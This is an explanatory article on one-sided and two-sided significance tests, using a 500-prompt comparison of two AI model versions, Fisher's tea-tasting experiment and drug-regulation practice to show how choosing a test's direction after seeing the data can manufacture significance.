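# One-sided and two-sided tests in AI safety evaluation, and what happens when the direction is chosen after seeing the data

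## What is the difference between a one-sided and a two-sided test?

A statistical hypothesis test checks whether data are hard to reconcile with a stated assumption, most often that two groups do not differ. A two-sided test counts results in either direction as evidence against that assumption. A one-sided test counts only results in one stated direction, as in the tea-tasting experiment that the statistician Ronald Fisher described in 1935. They are also called two-tailed and one-tailed tests, after the thin ends of the bell-shaped curve from which analysts usually read the result.

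In AI safety evaluation, the choice between a one-sided and a two-sided test comes up whenever someone compares two models, or two versions of one model, on a measure of harm. A developer may want to know whether the new version is safer than the old one, while an outside auditor may want to know whether it is more dangerous. They could run one-sided tests in opposite directions, or both could run the same two-sided test. The choice matters because the same data can meet the usual threshold for significance under one test but not the other.

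### The basic terms

The null hypothesis is the statement a test is meant to reject, often that two models or groups do not differ. In a one-sided test it can be wider, for instance that the new version is no safer than the old one. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) call this wider statement a one-sided or dividing hypothesis in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*. In practice the calculation is the same as for a null of no difference, because analysts assume the two versions are equally safe, which is the case within the wider null where a false appearance of improvement is most likely.

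The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. One-sided and two-sided tests differ in which results count as extreme. In a one-sided test for improvement, only improvements at least as large as the observed one count. A two-sided test also includes declines at least that large, which exactly doubles the p-value if the distribution of chance results is symmetric.

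A p-value is calculated on the assumption that the null hypothesis is true, so a p-value of 0.04 does not mean that the null hypothesis has a 4% chance of being true. Greenland and colleagues add that the calculation depends on many other assumptions, including that nobody used intermediate results to decide which analysis to present. Choosing the test's direction after seeing the data violates that assumption.

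The significance level, α, is the false-positive rate the analyst will tolerate, commonly 5%. A false positive (or type I error) means rejecting a true null hypothesis. The analyst fixes α before seeing the data and rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value is at or below α. Power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Designers of clinical trials usually aim for power between 80% and 90%.

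### Where each test rejects

Many tests reduce the data to a z-score, which is the observed difference divided by its standard error. The standard error is how much the estimate would typically vary if the whole study were repeated many times. When the null hypothesis is true and the sample is reasonably large, z follows the standard normal curve, a symmetric bell centred on zero. The rejection region is the range of z values for which the analyst rejects the null hypothesis. At the 5% level, with positive z meaning improvement, the regions are as follows.

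| Test | Rejection region | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided, for improvement | z above 1.645 | 5% in the upper tail |
| Two-sided | z above 1.96 or below −1.96 | 2.5% in each tail |

Both regions cover 5% of the curve, so both tests have the same overall false-positive rate, but the two-sided test splits it between the two tails. A z of 1.8 is therefore significant only in the one-sided test. A z of −3, a marked worsening, is highly significant in the two-sided test, but in the one-sided test for improvement it is not significant, just as a z of zero would not be.

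When someone acts only on improvements, a nominal two-sided 5% test works as a one-sided test at 2.5%, so it is stricter than its label suggests. Parmar, Sydes and Morris (2016), in *How do you design randomised trials for smaller populations?*, point out that in a trial of a new drug, "harm" and "no effect" lead to the same decision, which is not to use the drug.

### An example with 500 prompts

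Suppose two versions of a model answer the same 500 harmful prompts, and an evaluator marks each answer as harmful or safe. The old version gives 60 harmful answers (12%) and the new one gives 48 (9.6%). Because both versions answered the same prompts, the evaluator can also compare the two answers to each prompt.

| | New version harmful | New version safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version harmful | 34 | 26 | 60 |
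| Old version safe | 14 | 426 | 440 |
| Total | 48 | 452 | 500 |

The two versions got different results on 40 prompts. The new version fixed 26 of these and newly failed on 14. Only these changed prompts provide information about which version is safer. The 34 prompts on which both versions failed count toward both harmful totals, so they cancel in the subtraction 60 − 48, and the 426 on which both were safe count toward neither. The difference in harmful totals is therefore 26 − 14 = 12.

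Quinn McNemar built a test on this fact in 1947, and it is now commonly used to compare language models. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) applies it for this reason to models scored on the same sentence pairs. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) showed that deleting every item on which two models agree does not change the signal-to-noise ratio. Those items do affect the size of the effect, because twelve fewer harmful answers is a fall of 2.4 percentage points out of 500 prompts but 0.24 points out of 5,000.

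If the null hypothesis is true and the versions are equally safe, a changed prompt is as likely to be a new failure as a fix. The number of fixes then behaves like the number of heads in 40 flips of a fair coin. The one-sided p-value for improvement is the probability of 26 or more heads:

p = [C(40,26) + C(40,27) + … + C(40,40)] / 2⁴⁰ ≈ 0.040

where C(40,k) is the number of ways to get k heads in 40 flips. The two-sided p-value adds the mirror-image outcomes, 14 heads or fewer, and comes to 0.081. At the 5% level the one-sided test rejects the null hypothesis and the two-sided test does not.

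If the counts were reversed, so that the new version fixed 14 prompts and newly failed on 26, harmful answers would rise by 12. The two-sided p-value would still be 0.081, because the test counts differences in both directions. The one-sided p-value for improvement would be the probability of 14 or more heads, which is 0.98. A reader who saw only that figure might conclude that nothing had changed, even though the evidence of worsening is as strong as the earlier evidence of improvement. A one-sided test for worsening on these counts would give 0.040.

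With 40 changed prompts, the two tests disagree about improvement only when the new version fixes 26 of them, in which case only the one-sided test rejects. If the new version had fixed 27, the one-sided p-value would have been 0.019 and the two-sided 0.038, and both tests would have rejected. If it had fixed 25, the one-sided p-value would have been 0.077, and neither test would have rejected.

The example's scale is realistic. *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* (2026), a study of methods for making models write figuratively, compares conditions on 500 prompts each and applies the two-sided version of the exact coin-flip calculation to the outputs that changed.

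Other versions of McNemar's test give somewhat smaller p-values. In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) evaluated five versions in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. They found the exact version needlessly strict, with an average false-positive rate of 2.0% when 5% was allowed. The normal approximation averaged 4.3% and exceeded 5% in 29% of the scenarios, though never by more than half a percentage point. A compromise called the mid-p test, which counts only half the probability of the observed result, averaged 3.5% and never exceeded 5%.

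| Calculation for 26 fixed, 14 newly failed | One-sided p | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| Exact (coin flips) | 0.040 | 0.081 |
| Mid-p | 0.030 | 0.060 |
| Normal approximation | 0.029 | 0.058 |

Fagerland and colleagues advise against reporting the exact version, but its arithmetic is the easiest to follow. All three versions give a one-sided p-value below 0.05 and a two-sided p-value above it, so the choice among them does not affect the conclusion here.

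### The estimate and its intervals

A p-value does not measure how large the improvement is. That requires an estimate with a confidence interval, a range of effect sizes reasonably compatible with the data. Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models, and Meta's report on its Llama 3 models already gave such intervals for the scores of single models. When two models answer the same questions, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends computing the interval from the difference on each question instead of from the two overall scores.

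For the 500 prompts, score a fixed prompt +1, a newly failed prompt −1 and an unchanged prompt 0. The mean of these scores is 12/500, or 2.4 points. Their variance is 40/500 − (12/500)² ≈ 0.0794, and the standard error is the square root of 0.0794/500, about 1.26 points. The intervals follow directly:

- 95% interval: 2.4 ± 1.96 × 1.26, or about −0.1 to 4.9 points
- 90% interval: 2.4 ± 1.645 × 1.26, or about 0.3 to 4.5 points

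If the evaluator had treated the two sets of answers as unrelated samples, the standard error would have been 1.96 points and the 95% interval about −1.4 to 6.2. Even the one-sided p-value would have been 0.11. For this comparison, pairing matters more than the number of sides. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found roughly similar gains from pairing across more than 100,000 pairs of models. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models that each solve about half the problems must differ by 11 points to reach a two-sided p-value of 0.05 in an unpaired comparison. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and averaging over repeated answers as well reduces it to between 2 and 4.

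A 95% interval contains every effect size that a two-sided 5% test would not reject, so the test rejects "no difference" exactly when zero lies outside the interval. Here the 95% interval just includes zero, so the two-sided p-value is just above 0.05.

A one-sided 5% test corresponds to a two-sided 90% interval. The test for improvement puts its whole 5% in one tail, so the matching lower limit must leave 5% below it. An ordinary interval is symmetric, so it also leaves 5% above its upper limit, and 90% remains. In general, a one-sided test at level α corresponds to a two-sided interval of level 1 − 2α. *Non-inferiority test for a continuous variable with a flexible margin*, a methodological paper on clinical trials, includes simulations that support this. One-sided decisions based on the usual 95% interval produced false positives about 2.5% of the time, half the 5% one might expect from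 the label.

In the example, the 90% interval runs from 0.3 to 4.5 and excludes zero, as the one-sided p-value of 0.040 implies. An analyst with a strictly one-sided question can drop the upper limit and state, with 95% confidence, that the improvement is at least 0.3 points. *UK population norms for the modified dental anxiety scale with percentile calculator* gives clinicians the same method for a patient's score. They compute a 90% interval, ignore the limit they don't need and treat the other as a 95% limit.

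These intervals use the normal approximation, which is less accurate in small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated evaluations with known true scores and found that nominal 95% intervals from 100 questions contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. Intervals for paired comparisons also contained the true value too rarely in small samples. The problem is milder with 500 prompts, but a lower limit of −0.1 is too close to zero to support a firm conclusion either way.

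The intervals also treat the 500 prompts as a sample from a larger population of similar prompts. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US standards institute NIST in February 2026, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from its accuracy on questions of that kind in general. General accuracy is more uncertain, and two models can differ significantly on the fixed questions but not in general accuracy. A claim that a new version is safer in use usually covers prompts beyond the 500, so the wider interval is the relevant one.

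### What a one-sided test buys

The attraction of a one-sided test is power. Because the threshold in the chosen direction drops from 1.96 to 1.645, the analyst can detect the same improvement with fewer prompts. Miller gives the standard formula for a two-sided test, which in its simplest form reads

n = (1.96 + z)² × V / δ²

where n is the number of questions, δ the difference the analyst wants to be able to detect, V the variance of the question-by-question differences, and z a number set by the desired power: 0.84 for 80% and 1.28 for 90%. For a one-sided test, 1.645 takes the place of 1.96. V and δ are the same in both cases, so the two sample sizes stand in the ratio (1.96 + z)² to (1.645 + z)².

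| Power | Two-sided | One-sided | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7.85 | 6.18 | 21% |
| 90% | 10.51 | 8.56 | 18% |

In Miller's example, the variance is 1/9 and the analyst wants an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference. The two-sided test needs 969 questions, while the one-sided version of the formula gives about 763. Parmar and colleagues found the same proportional reduction when they redesigned a trial for osteosarcoma, a rare bone cancer. Moving to a one-sided test cut the number of patients needed from 820 to 646, and the required number of relapses, deaths and similar events from 250 to 197. That is a considerable reduction for a disease with 150 to 200 new cases a year in the United Kingdom.

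In the 500-prompt comparison, the one-sided test has more power than the two-sided test, but 500 prompts are still too few. If the true fall in harmful answers were 2.4 points and the result changed on 8% of prompts, the one-sided test would have a power of about 60% and the two-sided test slightly less than 50%. Reaching 80% would take roughly 850 prompts with the one-sided test and 1,080 with the two-sided test.

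A one-sided 5% test needs fewer prompts than a two-sided 5% test because it accepts twice the risk of falsely claiming an improvement. When the two versions are equally safe, that risk is 5% for the one-sided test and 2.5% for the two-sided test. The analyst also gives up the possibility of declaring a worsening. A one-sided test at 2.5% would need exactly as many prompts as the two-sided test at 5%.

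When testing for an improvement at the 5% level, the choice between a one-sided and a two-sided test changes the result only if the one-sided p-value is between 0.025 and 0.05. The 500-prompt result is in that range, at 0.040, so an evaluator could turn a non-significant result into a significant one by choosing the one-sided test after seeing the counts of 26 and 14.

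## Why did Fisher's tea-tasting experiment count only one direction?

Fisher counted only one direction because the taster's own claim specified it before she drank any tea. *Mathematics of a Lady Tasting Tea* (Fisher, 1956), a reprint of the second chapter of his 1935 book *The Design of Experiments*, describes a woman who said she could taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into the cup first. She claimed to know which was which, a stronger claim than saying that the two kinds taste different, so Fisher counted only correct answers as evidence for her.

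### The design and its arithmetic

The experimenter prepares eight cups, four with milk first and four with tea first, and uses dice, cards or a table of random numbers to set the order of serving. The taster knows in advance that there are four of each kind and must divide the cups into the two groups, so for each milk-first cup she misses, she also mistakes a tea-first cup for a milk-first one.

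Choosing four cups one after another gives 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 = 1,680 ordered sequences. Each set of four cups appears in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 of these sequences, so there are 1,680 / 24 = 70 different sets, and only one has all four cups right. To get three right, she must pick three of the four milk-first cups (4 ways) and one of the four tea-first cups (4 ways), which makes 4 × 4 = 16 sets. The other counts are calculated the same way.

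| Milk-first cups she finds | Sets of four | Probability if she is guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.014 |
| 3 | 16 | 0.229 |
| 2 | 36 | 0.514 |
| 1 | 16 | 0.229 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.014 |

The random order makes these probabilities exact. Fisher pointed out that nobody can make eight cups identical in every other respect, because the china, the strength of the tea and the temperature will all vary a little. But even if such differences made her certain to pick four particular cups, those four would still have exactly one chance in 70 of being the milk-first ones.

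A perfect score therefore has a p-value of 1/70, or 0.014. The p-value for three right also includes the chance of a perfect score, so it is 17/70, or 0.243. Fisher explained why the better result is included. Suppose that three right had one chance in 70 and four right had 16 chances in 70. Three right would then be rare, but it would not be evidence of skill, because a guesser would often do better.

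Only a perfect score is significant at the 5% level. Fisher's account leaves the outcome unclear. In *Discovering experimental design*, Fanshawe identifies the taster as Muriel Bristol and notes that other writers have said she could tell the difference.

### What a perfectly wrong score would mean

Fisher asked experimenters to forecast every possible result beforehand and "to have decided without ambiguity what interpretation shall be placed upon each one". His own chapter does not quite do this. If the taster gets all the cups right, she has made good her claim. If she gets three of each kind right, she shows a bias "in the right direction" that is not significant. Fisher also counted the one way of getting every cup wrong, but did not say what an experimenter should conclude from it.

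A guesser has a 1 in 70 chance of getting every cup right and the same chance of getting every cup wrong. Getting every cup wrong would therefore be good evidence that the taster can tell the two kinds apart but swaps their labels. A two-sided test counts both extremes, so its p-value for a perfect score is 2/70, or 0.029. It is in effect a test of whether she can sort the cups into two unnamed groups of four, which a guesser would do correctly one time in 35 because there are 35 ways to divide them.

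Fisher came close to this point in a warning about sugar. If someone sweetened all the milk-first cups and none of the others, the taster could easily separate the two groups, and she would label them either all right or all wrong. She would then get a perfect score 35 times in 70 instead of once in 70, even if she couldn't taste whether the milk was poured first. Fisher wanted to show how a careless design ruins the test, but the example also shows that a taster can sort the cups correctly without knowing which group is milk-first.

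The direction comes from the claim being tested, not from Fisher's null hypothesis. The null hypothesis is that the order of pouring has no influence on the taster's judgments, and a perfectly wrong score contradicts that as strongly as a perfectly right one. A taster who gets every cup wrong fails to support the one-sided claim that she does better than chance, but she supports the two-sided claim that her answers differ from chance.

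Fisher's one-sided test also had no more power to detect a skilled taster than a two-sided test would have had. With eight cups, four of each kind, a perfect score is significant at the 5% level in both tests, but getting three of the four right isn't significant in either. Unlike the one-sided test, the two-sided test could also have detected a taster who could tell the cups apart but swapped the labels.

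### Designs in which the choice of sides decides

With other numbers of cups, the choice between a one-sided and a two-sided test does change the verdict. Fisher discussed several variations in the same chapter and always counted in one direction. The two-sided figures below are twice his.

| Design and result | One-sided p | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| 6 cups, three of each kind, all right | 1/20 = 0.050 | 0.100 |
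| 8 cups, four of each kind, all right | 1/70 = 0.014 | 0.029 |
| 8 cups, a coin toss for each, one wrong | 9/256 = 0.035 | 0.070 |
| 12 cups, six of each kind, one of each wrong | 37/924 = 0.040 | 0.080 |

With six cups, a perfect score just reaches the 5% level in the one-sided test, under the usual rule that a p-value of exactly 0.05 counts, but doesn't reach it in the two-sided test. Fisher was stricter, and thought an experimenter who wished to ignore results as common as one in 20 would be wasting time with six cups.

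The twelve-cup design is more revealing, because Fisher called that result significant and his verdict depends on counting only one direction. He introduced the design because the taster might fairly object that she claimed only to be right more often than not, and would want an experiment that allowed for an occasional mistake. The one-sided and two-sided p-values are almost the same as those for the 500-prompt comparison, 0.040 and 0.081.

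Fisher also accepted one mistake in eight when a coin toss decides how to make each cup. But he preferred four cups of each kind, because the coin would occasionally make all eight alike and leave the taster nothing to compare. When Fanshawe gave the problem to 61 groups of medical students, 28 chose the coin-toss design and 20 chose Fisher's. Some of the coin-toss groups, who like Fisher counted only correct answers, calculated that the probability of getting seven or more right by guessing is 0.035 and thought seven might be enough.

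### How Neyman and Pearson made the direction explicit

Fisher named no alternative hypothesis, a statement of what might be true if the null hypothesis is false. He argued that "she can discriminate to some extent" is too vague to calculate with, because it does not specify how often she would be right. For the same reason, he thought that an error "of the second kind", failing to reject a false null hypothesis, had no meaning in a simple significance test. He could calculate probabilities only by assuming that the null hypothesis was true.

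The analyst must still decide which results count as extreme, because those probabilities do not determine it. Senn (2014), in *Fisher's alternative to the alternative*, observes that a null hypothesis has implications for infinitely many test statistics (numbers calculated from the data to judge the hypothesis) and that the analyst has to choose one. In the tea experiment, the statistic could be the number of milk-first cups she finds, or how far that number lies from two, the average for a guesser. The null hypothesis gives exact probabilities for both, but the p-value for a perfect score is 1/70 with the first and 2/70 with the second. Fisher chose the direction when he decided to count correct cups.

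In the late 1920s and early 1930s, the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson required the analyst to state the alternatives as well. The analyst fixes the false-positive rate and then looks for the test with that rate that has the most power against the stated alternatives. Neyman later applied this method to the tea-tasting experiment. According to Fanshawe, he mainly considered cups served in four pairs, each with one cup of each kind, and studied how the power depends on the taster's chance of being right.

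Suppose, for example, that she judges six pairs, and let θ be the probability that she judges a pair correctly. The null hypothesis is θ = 1/2. She gets all six right with probability θ⁶.

| Rule for rejecting the null hypothesis | False-positive rate | Power if θ = 0.9 | Power if θ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six right | 1.6% | 53% | 0.0001% |
| Six right or six wrong | 3.1% | 53% | 53% |

If the stated alternative is θ > 1/2, the best test rejects only at high scores, and the same test is best however skilled she is. If the alternative is θ ≠ 1/2, no single test is best against every possibility, because the analyst has to split the false-positive rate between high and low scores. In this approach, the analyst's written alternative determines the number of sides, so a reader can check whether that alternative matches the claim.

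In a letter to the biologist Chester Bliss, Fisher objected that Neyman and Pearson's method gives definite results only by relying on "hidden postulates", which one could justifiably believe only after long experience. Senn takes these postulates to be the alternative hypotheses. The objection is reasonable when the alternative specifies the size or form of an effect that nobody has yet measured. It is weaker when the alternative states only a direction, because that assumes much less, and Fisher himself relied on a direction when he counted correct cups. The statistician Erich Lehmann compared the two theories and concluded that they complement each other in their main practical aspects, despite basic philosophical differences.

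### Fisher's exact test for two groups

The tea calculation also works for comparing two groups. Treated and untreated patients, for instance, can replace the milk-first and tea-first cups, and successes and failures can replace the taster's labels. The calculation is called Fisher's exact test, and researchers still use it for small samples, as in a 2026 laboratory trial of AI help for novices in biology.

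In *The Logic of Inductive Inference*, Fisher (1935) applied it to data that the psychiatrist Johannes Lange had collected on the twins of convicted criminals. Ten of the 13 identical twins also had convictions, compared with 2 of the 17 same-sex fraternal twins.

| | Convicted | Not convicted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical twins | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| Fraternal twins | 2 | 15 | 17 |
| Total | 12 | 18 | 30 |

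Fisher held the totals fixed and asked how the 12 convictions could fall between the two groups. The number among fraternal twins could be anything from 0 to 12. If the kind of twin makes no difference, the probability of x convictions among them is

P(x) = C(13, 12 − x) × C(17, x) / C(30, 12)

For x = 0, 1 and 2 this gives 1, 102 and 2,992 chances in 6,653,325. They add up to 3,095, or about one in 2,150.

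Fisher described this as the frequency of a discrepancy "as great or greater than that observed", but he counted only one end of the range. The average number of convictions among fraternal twins under the null hypothesis is 6.8, so the observed 2 is 4.8 below it. Twelve would be 5.2 above it, a larger discrepancy with 476 chances, but Fisher left it out. The omission does no harm with evidence this strong, and the question was hardly whether fraternal twins are more alike than identical ones. He used the same one-sided calculation to set a lower limit, finding that at the 5% level the ratio of criminals to non-criminals must be at least three and a half times as high among the identical twins.

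Statisticians have argued for decades over whether to hold both sets of totals fixed. The tea experiment's design fixes both, since there are four cups of each kind and the taster must name four. In a comparison of two groups, the researcher usually fixes the group sizes but not the number of successes. George Barnard proposed a test for this case in 1945. If all three people in one group succeed and all three in the other fail, Fisher's one-sided p-value is 1/20, the same as for a perfect score in a tea test with six cups, while Barnard's is at most 1/64.

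Yates (1984), in *Tests of Significance for 2 X 2 Contingency Tables*, traced the gap between 1/64 and 1/20 to a single factor, the 20/64 chance of getting three successes in total when each person has an even chance of success. Multiplying that by 1/20, the chance that all three successes then fall in the named group, gives 1/64. Yates, a longtime colleague of Fisher's, argued that the total contains no extra information about the difference between the groups, so its probability should not enter the calculation. Barnard had accepted that view by 1949, though many later statisticians still called Fisher's test too strict.

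### Why the two-sided version has several definitions

When the two groups are the same size, each result has an equally likely mirror image, so the two-sided p-value is double the one-sided p-value. When the groups are unequal, there may be no mirror image, so analysts have to decide what counts as equally extreme in the other direction.

The two-sided p-value can be defined as twice the one-sided p-value, or as the sum of the probabilities of all tables that are no more likely than the observed one. The standard function in the statistical software R uses the sum. For the twins, doubling gives 6,190 chances in 6,653,325 and summing gives 3,571, both below one in a thousand.

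In a smaller experiment, the definition of the two-sided p-value can determine whether a result is significant at the 0.05 level. Suppose the taster receives seven cups, three with milk first and four with tea first, and has to pick out the three. There are 35 possible choices, so a perfect score has a one-sided p-value of 1/35, or 0.029. She could miss all three in four ways, which makes a perfectly wrong score four times as likely as a perfect one, so the summed two-sided p-value excludes it and is also 0.029. The doubled p-value is 0.057. A perfectly wrong score also no longer suggests swapped labels, because a taster who could separate the cups into groups of three and four would know from the group sizes which was which.

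Yates argued for doubling because the two tails should be kept distinct. In a trial of a new serum, the relevant probability is that of a benefit at least as large as the one observed, or of a harm at least as large if the serum appears to do harm. Doubling also limits the false-positive rate of a 5% test to 2.5% in each direction. Summing limits only the total, so most or all of the 5% can fall on one side. In the seven-cup experiment, the entire false-positive rate of 2.9% falls on one side, so the test is in effect one-sided.

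## When is a one-sided test justified?

Both defenders and critics of one-sided tests usually expect the analyst to choose the direction before seeing the data. They disagree about whether a directional claim is enough or the analyst also needs a reason to believe that a result in the opposite direction would not matter. Drug regulators accept one-sided tests but prefer them to use half the significance level of a two-sided test.

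### The case for matching the test to the claim

If a researcher predicts an improvement, only an improvement can support the prediction, but a two-sided test reserves half of its false-positive rate for declines. Lakens (2016) gives the example of a lecturer who wants to know whether weekly quizzes raise exam grades. The lecturer will introduce quizzes only if grades improve, so a decline would lead to the same decision as no effect.

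Most published predictions have a direction. *Determining the power of a 1-sided z-test* (Liang, Preacher and colleagues, 2025) cites reviews of more than 490 published analyses, in which over 90% of some 2,700 hypotheses were directional. It also gives two examples from regulation. Regulators will not approve a new insomnia drug if it is less effective than a placebo. They will not require a warning label on a product containing bisphenol-A, a chemical in can linings, if the chemical turns out to be harmless or beneficial.

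In *Using multiple outcomes in intervention studies*, Bishop, Lakens and Sainani (2023) extend the argument to intervention research in general, where they think it reasonable to assume that the researcher predicts an improvement. They acknowledge that interventions can cause harm, but would still use a one-sided test unless harm is the focus of the study.

Two-sided tests also have a logical gap, because rejecting "no difference" strictly shows only that two quantities differ, and readers take the direction from the data. This is safe with an ordinary z-test, where the chance of a significant result in the wrong direction is never more than 2.5%, but not with every test. *The case for balanced hypothesis tests and equal-tailed confidence intervals* (Gillibert, Bénichou and Falissard, 2021) examines a test that compares two diagnostic scores by adding up the gaps between their accuracy curves,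 regardless of which curve is higher. When the curves crossed and the two scores were almost equally accurate overall, 44% of simulated studies would have led a reader to name the wrong score as better. Of 46 published studies that had used the test, 32 concluded that one score was better.

The other argument for one-sided tests is efficiency. Liang and colleagues give a formula that converts the power of a two-sided z-test, π₂, into the power of the one-sided test on the same data, π₁:

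π₁ ≈ Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) − Φ⁻¹(α/2) + Φ⁻¹(π₂))

where Φ(z) is the area under the normal curve below z, and Φ⁻¹ converts an area back into a z value. At the 5% level, a study with 80% power in a two-sided test has 88% power in a one-sided test.

Hales (2024), in *One-tailed tests*, argues that psychologists should use preregistered one-sided tests more often, but acknowledges that this gain depends on having the direction right. If the effect is just as large but in the other direction, the two-sided test still has 80% power and the one-sided test has practically none. A researcher who wants to detect an effect in either direction therefore gains power on average only if they predict the direction correctly more than 91% of the time (0.80/0.876). Lakens's lecturer does not face this trade-off, because they have no use for a finding that quizzes lower grades.

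### Why expecting a direction may not be enough

The psychologist H. D. Kimmel proposed in 1957 that a one-sided test is acceptable in three situations:

- A difference in the unpredicted direction would be meaningless.
- A difference in the unpredicted direction would never lead to a different action from no difference at all.
- A theory predicts the direction, and no existing theory predicts the opposite.

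A theory that predicts the opposite effect is often hard to rule out. In a comment on Lakens's post, the social psychologist Lee Jussim described two plausible theories of how racial stereotypes affect the assessment of job applicants. Stereotypes might lead employers to rate Black applicants lower than equally qualified white applicants. But employers might also rate a strong Black applicant higher, because they assume the applicant had to overcome discrimination. A one-sided test of the first theory could not provide evidence for the second.

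The statisticians Martin Bland and Douglas Altman, writing in the *British Medical Journal* in 1994, thought a one-sided test appropriate when a large difference in one direction would lead to the same action as no difference. They said explicitly that expecting a direction does not justify a one-sided test. Their example was a trial in which researchers hoped that oral magnesium would reduce heart problems and found that it increased them. They argued that if a new treatment kills many patients, researchers should ask why rather than simply abandon it.

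Some one-sided tests do meet the condition about action. Banerjee, Chitnis and colleagues (2009), in *Hypothesis testing, type I and type II errors*, suggest testing only whether a drug has more side effects than a placebo, because they don't think it is worth testing whether it has fewer. A safety regulator would have no reason to intervene if the drug had fewer side effects or if there were no difference.

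Ruxton and Neuhäuser (2010), in *When should we use one-tailed hypothesis testing?*, ask researchers who use a one-tailed test to explain in their paper why they are more interested in one direction than the other, and why they would treat a large difference in the unexpected direction the same as a nonsignificant difference in the expected direction. Almost anyone with a prediction can give the first explanation, but the second is much harder because few researchers would ignore a large effect that contradicted their prediction.

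Hurlbert and Lombardi (2009) surveyed two journals and judged that none of the hundreds of one-sided tests they found had a logical justification. *Final collapse of the Neyman-Pearson decision theoretic framework* summarises the survey, which covered the 1989 and 2005 volumes. On average, more than 24% of articles in *Animal Behaviour* and more than 13% in *Oecologia* used one-sided tests.

Hurlbert and Lombardi blame the problem partly on confusing a research hypothesis, such as a theory about why animals behave as they do, with a statistical hypothesis about one dataset. In their view, a significance test only summarises certain properties of the data, so a directional theory does not require a directional test.

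Lakens agrees that researchers should report surprising results, but argues that this does not justify a two-sided test. A researcher who predicted an improvement and found a decline has a new hypothesis, and cannot test it with a p-value from the data that suggested it. The researcher can still describe the size and direction of the decline, or add a measure of how well competing hypotheses fit the data.

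That reply is right about a researcher who planned to test only for improvement. But a researcher who chose a two-sided test before collecting the data also planned to test for a decline, and can report a valid p-value for a result in either direction. Lakens recommends a test with unequal tails to researchers who want to test both directions but have more power in the one they care about.

The two camps differ mainly over what a test is for. Lakens treats it as a rule for deciding whether to act, while Hurlbert and Lombardi treat it as a summary of evidence for readers who may face different decisions. A one-sided test is easier to defend as a decision rule, but it still needs a separate check for harm. Parmar and colleagues, who favour one-sided tests for most trials of new treatments, say that a trial should be stopped early if planned interim analyses show the treatment is doing badly.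 They consider it wasteful and harmful to run a trial to the end and find highly significant evidence against the treatment.

### Why drug regulators halve the significance level

The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) sets common standards for drug trials. In its 1998 statistics guideline, E9, it calls the choice between one-sided and two-sided tests controversial and asks researchers to justify a one-sided test in advance. The ICH also prefers that they run the test at half the significance level of the corresponding two-sided test, usually 2.5% instead of 5%, so that it is consistent with the two-sided confidence intervals they use to estimate the size of an effect.

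Halving the significance level of the one-sided test gives it the same threshold for claiming an improvement as the two-sided test. The 500-prompt comparison, in which the new version fixed 26 prompts and newly failed on 14, illustrates the effect of halving the level.

| Test | z needed to claim improvement | Exact p-value for 26 fixed, 14 newly failed | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided, 5% | 1.645 | 0.040 | Yes |
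| Two-sided, 5% | 1.96 | 0.081 | No |
| One-sided, 2.5% | 1.96 | 0.040 | No |

If one-sided and two-sided tests both use a 5% threshold, a researcher with a two-sided p-value of 0.08 has a reason to switch to a one-sided test. Hurlbert and Lombardi describe how easily the researcher can invent a prediction afterwards, redo the test as one-sided and obtain 0.04. *The Search for Significance*, a study of p-values in experimental psychology, points out that readers have no way to verify when a researcher chose the test. According to East Carolina University's *One-Tailed NHST*, a teaching page for psychology students, readers are likely to be most suspicious when a result is significant only in the one-sided test.

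A researcher gains nothing by switching to a one-sided test if the significance level is also halved. For an improvement, the one-sided p-value is half the two-sided one, but the threshold is halved too, so the improvement is significant in both tests or in neither. In Liang and colleagues' example, a z of 1.78 gives a one-sided p-value of 0.0377 and a two-sided p-value of 0.0754, and the result would not be significant in either test.

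This equivalence requires a two-sided test that splits its false-positive rate equally between the two directions. In the seven-cup version of the tea experiment, a perfect score has a p-value of 0.029 in both the one-sided test and the summed two-sided test. This p-value misses the one-sided 2.5% threshold but meets the two-sided 5% threshold, so the researcher has an incentive to choose the two-sided test. Partly for this reason, Gillibert and colleagues want statisticians to check the error rate of a two-sided test separately in each direction.

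Halving the level for a one-sided test also keeps the regulator's risk unchanged. Gillibert and colleagues report the psychologist John Overall's argument that only one kind of false positive matters in drug regulation, approving a drug that does not work. If companies switched from two-sided to one-sided 5% tests, that risk would double. A reader of Lakens's post made the same point about the lecturer, who would adopt useless quizzes twice as often.

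*That's Not a Two-Sided Test!* (Rubin, 2022) objects to the way many researchers combine a two-sided p-value with a directional claim. If the two-sided p-value is 0.04, the p-value for the directional claim is 0.02, so reporting 0.04 understates the evidence. A researcher who uses the halved level can accept this point, because comparing 0.02 with 0.025 gives the same verdict as comparing 0.04 with 0.05.

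Rubin argues in *one sided tests* that researchers who run one-sided tests in both directions should not halve the significance threshold, α, because each test concerns a separate hypothesis. That is reasonable if readers judge each claim on its own. But when two models are equally safe, a researcher who tests both directions at 5% will report a difference 10% of the time. A developer or regulator who might act on either claim has reason to care about that combined error rate.

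If the significance level is halved, a one-sided test needs as many patients or prompts as a two-sided test. Halving removes the incentive to choose a direction just to reach significance, but the test still does not distinguish a harmful treatment from a useless one.

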